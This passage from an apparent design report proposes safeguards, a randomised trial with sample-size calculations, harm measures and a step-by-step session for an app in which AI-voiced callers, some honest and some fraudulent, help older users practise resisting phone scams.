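| An exit the AI never argues against | Yuan and colleagues' caller kept going after a student chose to hang up | One clear example |
| Immediate, specific explanation | McGuire's repaired beliefs, and Greenspan and Loftus's debriefs | Strong, but from other settings |
| Practice with honest messages | *Bad News* lowered trust in true news until feedback was added | Strong for the problem, fair for the remedy |
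| Screening | Some users are more easily harmed | Weak |
| No commercial aim | Consumer law, and the user's interests | A matter of principle, with no trial |
| Deletion of records | Fraudsters could use a list of people's weak points | Good reasoning, with no known case |
| Independent review | The Zurich researchers could ignore advice | Standard in research, with no evidence of how well it works for apps |

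A weak attack needs limits that somebody can check. A police officer and three security researchers reviewed the list of tactics that Deng and colleagues allowed their AI scammer to use. A researcher at each session was ready to stop the session if the AI strayed, but never had to. An app has no researcher in the room, so a second program would have to watch for forbidden tactics. Automatic recognition of manipulation worked badly in Smith and colleagues' pilot, so an app should keep to scripts narrow enough to check. It should also use a made-up bank, so that any lingering distrust doesn't attach to Maria's real bank.

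Ordinary software, rather than the AI, should control the exit. Yuan and colleagues' emergency keyword, which ended the simulation and led to support resources, is a start, but an app should also treat refusal differently from hesitation. The caller may press Maria while she wavers, because she came to practise resisting that pressure. Once she hangs up or says she is leaving, the software should end the call without input from the model. People who leave early also need the explanation, since they may have heard several false claims and none of the answers to them.

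Screening users is difficult. After a pilot, Deng and colleagues replaced their screening questionnaire with a short chat with each person, because the questionnaire tired older participants. An app that asks about trauma or mental illness would also create a sensitive record. It could instead list reasons to choose a different lesson, such as a recent fraud or a fear of being watched, and offer the same material as text without storing the answer. Some people will ignore the list, so this gives only partial protection. Children are better left out until somebody has studied them.

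A commercial aim changes the exercise. If an app sells insurance at the end of a frightening practice call, the company has used the user's fear to make a sale. The AI Act may not prohibit this, because buying a needless policy isn't always a significant harm, but EU consumer law doesn't require significant harm. A bank that offers practice calls has a milder conflict of interest, since it gains if customers become more careful, but it still should not be able to see which customers failed.

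Record-keeping can be simple. Deng and colleagues collected only age, gender and education, and removed any personal details from their transcripts. An app can delete the recording after the explanation and keep only the date of the next reminder. It could then no longer tailor calls to Maria's past mistakes, but the benefit of tailoring them is unproven.

### A test before release

Even with these safeguards, a rehearsal might not work, so a developer needs to test it in a trial against the best alternatives that don't involve an attack. One group could take practice calls, some honest and some fraudulent. A second could spend the same time advising AI characters who describe such calls, and get the same explanation as the first group. This alternative is worth testing because the helpers in Deng and colleagues' trial scored at least as well as the people who faced a scammer. A third group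 could receive a one-page guide and an occasional reminder to hang up and ring the bank. The developer should release the rehearsal only if it beats both alternatives.

The size of the trial depends on the smallest benefit worth detecting. For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual approximation is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 per cent power, so it would detect a real effect of size d four times out of five. For d = 0.2, the formula gives 15.7 ÷ 0.04, or about 393 people per group.

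The last two columns allow for dropouts. In Deng and colleagues' trial, 58 per cent of participants provided usable results a month later. In the large video booster experiment, fewer than 40 per cent completed every session on time.

| Effect to detect (d) | A comparable figure | People needed at the final test, per group | To recruit if 58% return | To recruit if 40% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
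| 0.35 | What Smith and colleagues assumed when planning their trial of labels | 130 | 220 | 330 |
| 0.2 | Inoculation's advantage over supportive messages | 393 | 670 | 980 |
| 0.15 | Yuan and colleagues' result against an article | 698 | 1,200 | 1,750 |
| 0.1 | The smallest effect that mattered to the YouTube researchers | 1,570 | 2,690 | 3,930 |

Smith and colleagues based their assumed effect on comparisons with little or no protection, so it is too large for a trial against a good alternative. An effect of 0.2 is a more sensible target, which requires nearly 1,200 people across the three groups at the final test. Deng and colleagues' groups were only large enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.65 or more. Recruiting more people makes up for the number who drop out but not for the bias that dropout can cause, so the analysis should include everyone assigned to a group, as far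 as the data allow.

Participants should take the main test about three months after their last session, with no earlier test, because an immediate test would itself be practice. A separate, smaller sample could take the test immediately. Each person would respond to several fraudulent and several honest conversations, some using tactics the training never covered. Researchers can then calculate discernment and response bias separately.

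The trial could end with one unannounced call to volunteers who had agreed to receive it. A human actor could make the call, which avoids the question of whether an AI would have to identify itself first. The actor should stop as soon as a person agrees to read out a code, so that nobody reveals a real one. Yes-or-no results need large samples. If 20 per cent of one group would give the code and 15 per cent of the other, the trial needs about 900 people in each group to have 80 per cent power to detect the difference.

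The researchers should also look for harm, and decide beforehand how much they would accept. They would measure:

- how often people refuse honest calls
- whether people still believe the practice caller's false claims a week later, in a separate sample, so that the questions don't act as a reminder
- distress straight after the session and on the following day
- how long people stay on the line with a suspicious caller, compared with how confident they feel
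- how many people leave during the attack, and why

Finding no significant difference on these measures would not show that the rehearsal is safe, because a small trial can miss a real harm. Suppose people refuse 20 per cent of honest calls and the developer wants to rule out a rise of more than five percentage points. With one honest call per person, the trial would need about 1,000 people in each group. It makes sense to include several calls per person, which would reduce that number.

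A trial of this size cannot rule out rare harms. If none of 393 people suffers a severe reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 130 (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is roughly three divided by the number of people). At that rate, more than 7,000 in a million users would suffer one. A developer would therefore need to release the app gradually and give users an easy way to report harm to someone outside the company.

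### One session, step by step

A session that follows these rules might take Maria about 15 minutes. Deng and colleagues found in their pilot that older people tired noticeably after 30 minutes.

1. **Choice.** The app explains that an AI will voice every caller, that some callers will lie and put pressure on her, and that nobody else will see how she does. It lists reasons to choose the text version instead, which covers the same material.
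2. **Request.** Maria says that she wants to practise. The app asks her to invent any personal details and shows her the button that ends a call.
3. **Change of role.** A guide with its own name and voice announces that the practice calls are starting. A label saying "AI practice" stays on the screen.
4. **Calls.** Three callers ring, each for up to three minutes, in an order she can't predict. At least one is honest and at least one is a fraudster. They work for made-up organisations, and the fraudsters use only tactics from a reviewed list.
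5. **Exit.** When Maria hangs up, the call ends at once. If she asks whether a caller is human, the guide tells her. If she starts to read out what looks like a real card number, the software cuts the line and deletes the number.
6. **Explanation.** The guide returns and tells her which callers were honest. It corrects each false claim by name, including the claim that banks move customers' money to a "safe account". If she gave a code, it describes what a real fraudster would have done next. If she hung up early on a fraudster, it tells her that she was right and what the caller would have tried.
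7. **Her own words.** Maria says what she will do when a real caller asks for a code, and practises ringing back on a number that she has looked up herself.
8. **Sorting.** She judges four short messages, two of them honest, and learns after each whether she was right. Rejecting an honest message counts as a mistake.
9. **Check.** The app asks how she feels and offers the number of a human helpline. It doesn't advertise anything.
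10. **Deletion.** The app erases the recordings and her answers, and keeps only a date about ten days away. On that day it sends her a one-minute reminder of the explanation, and she decides whether she wants another call.
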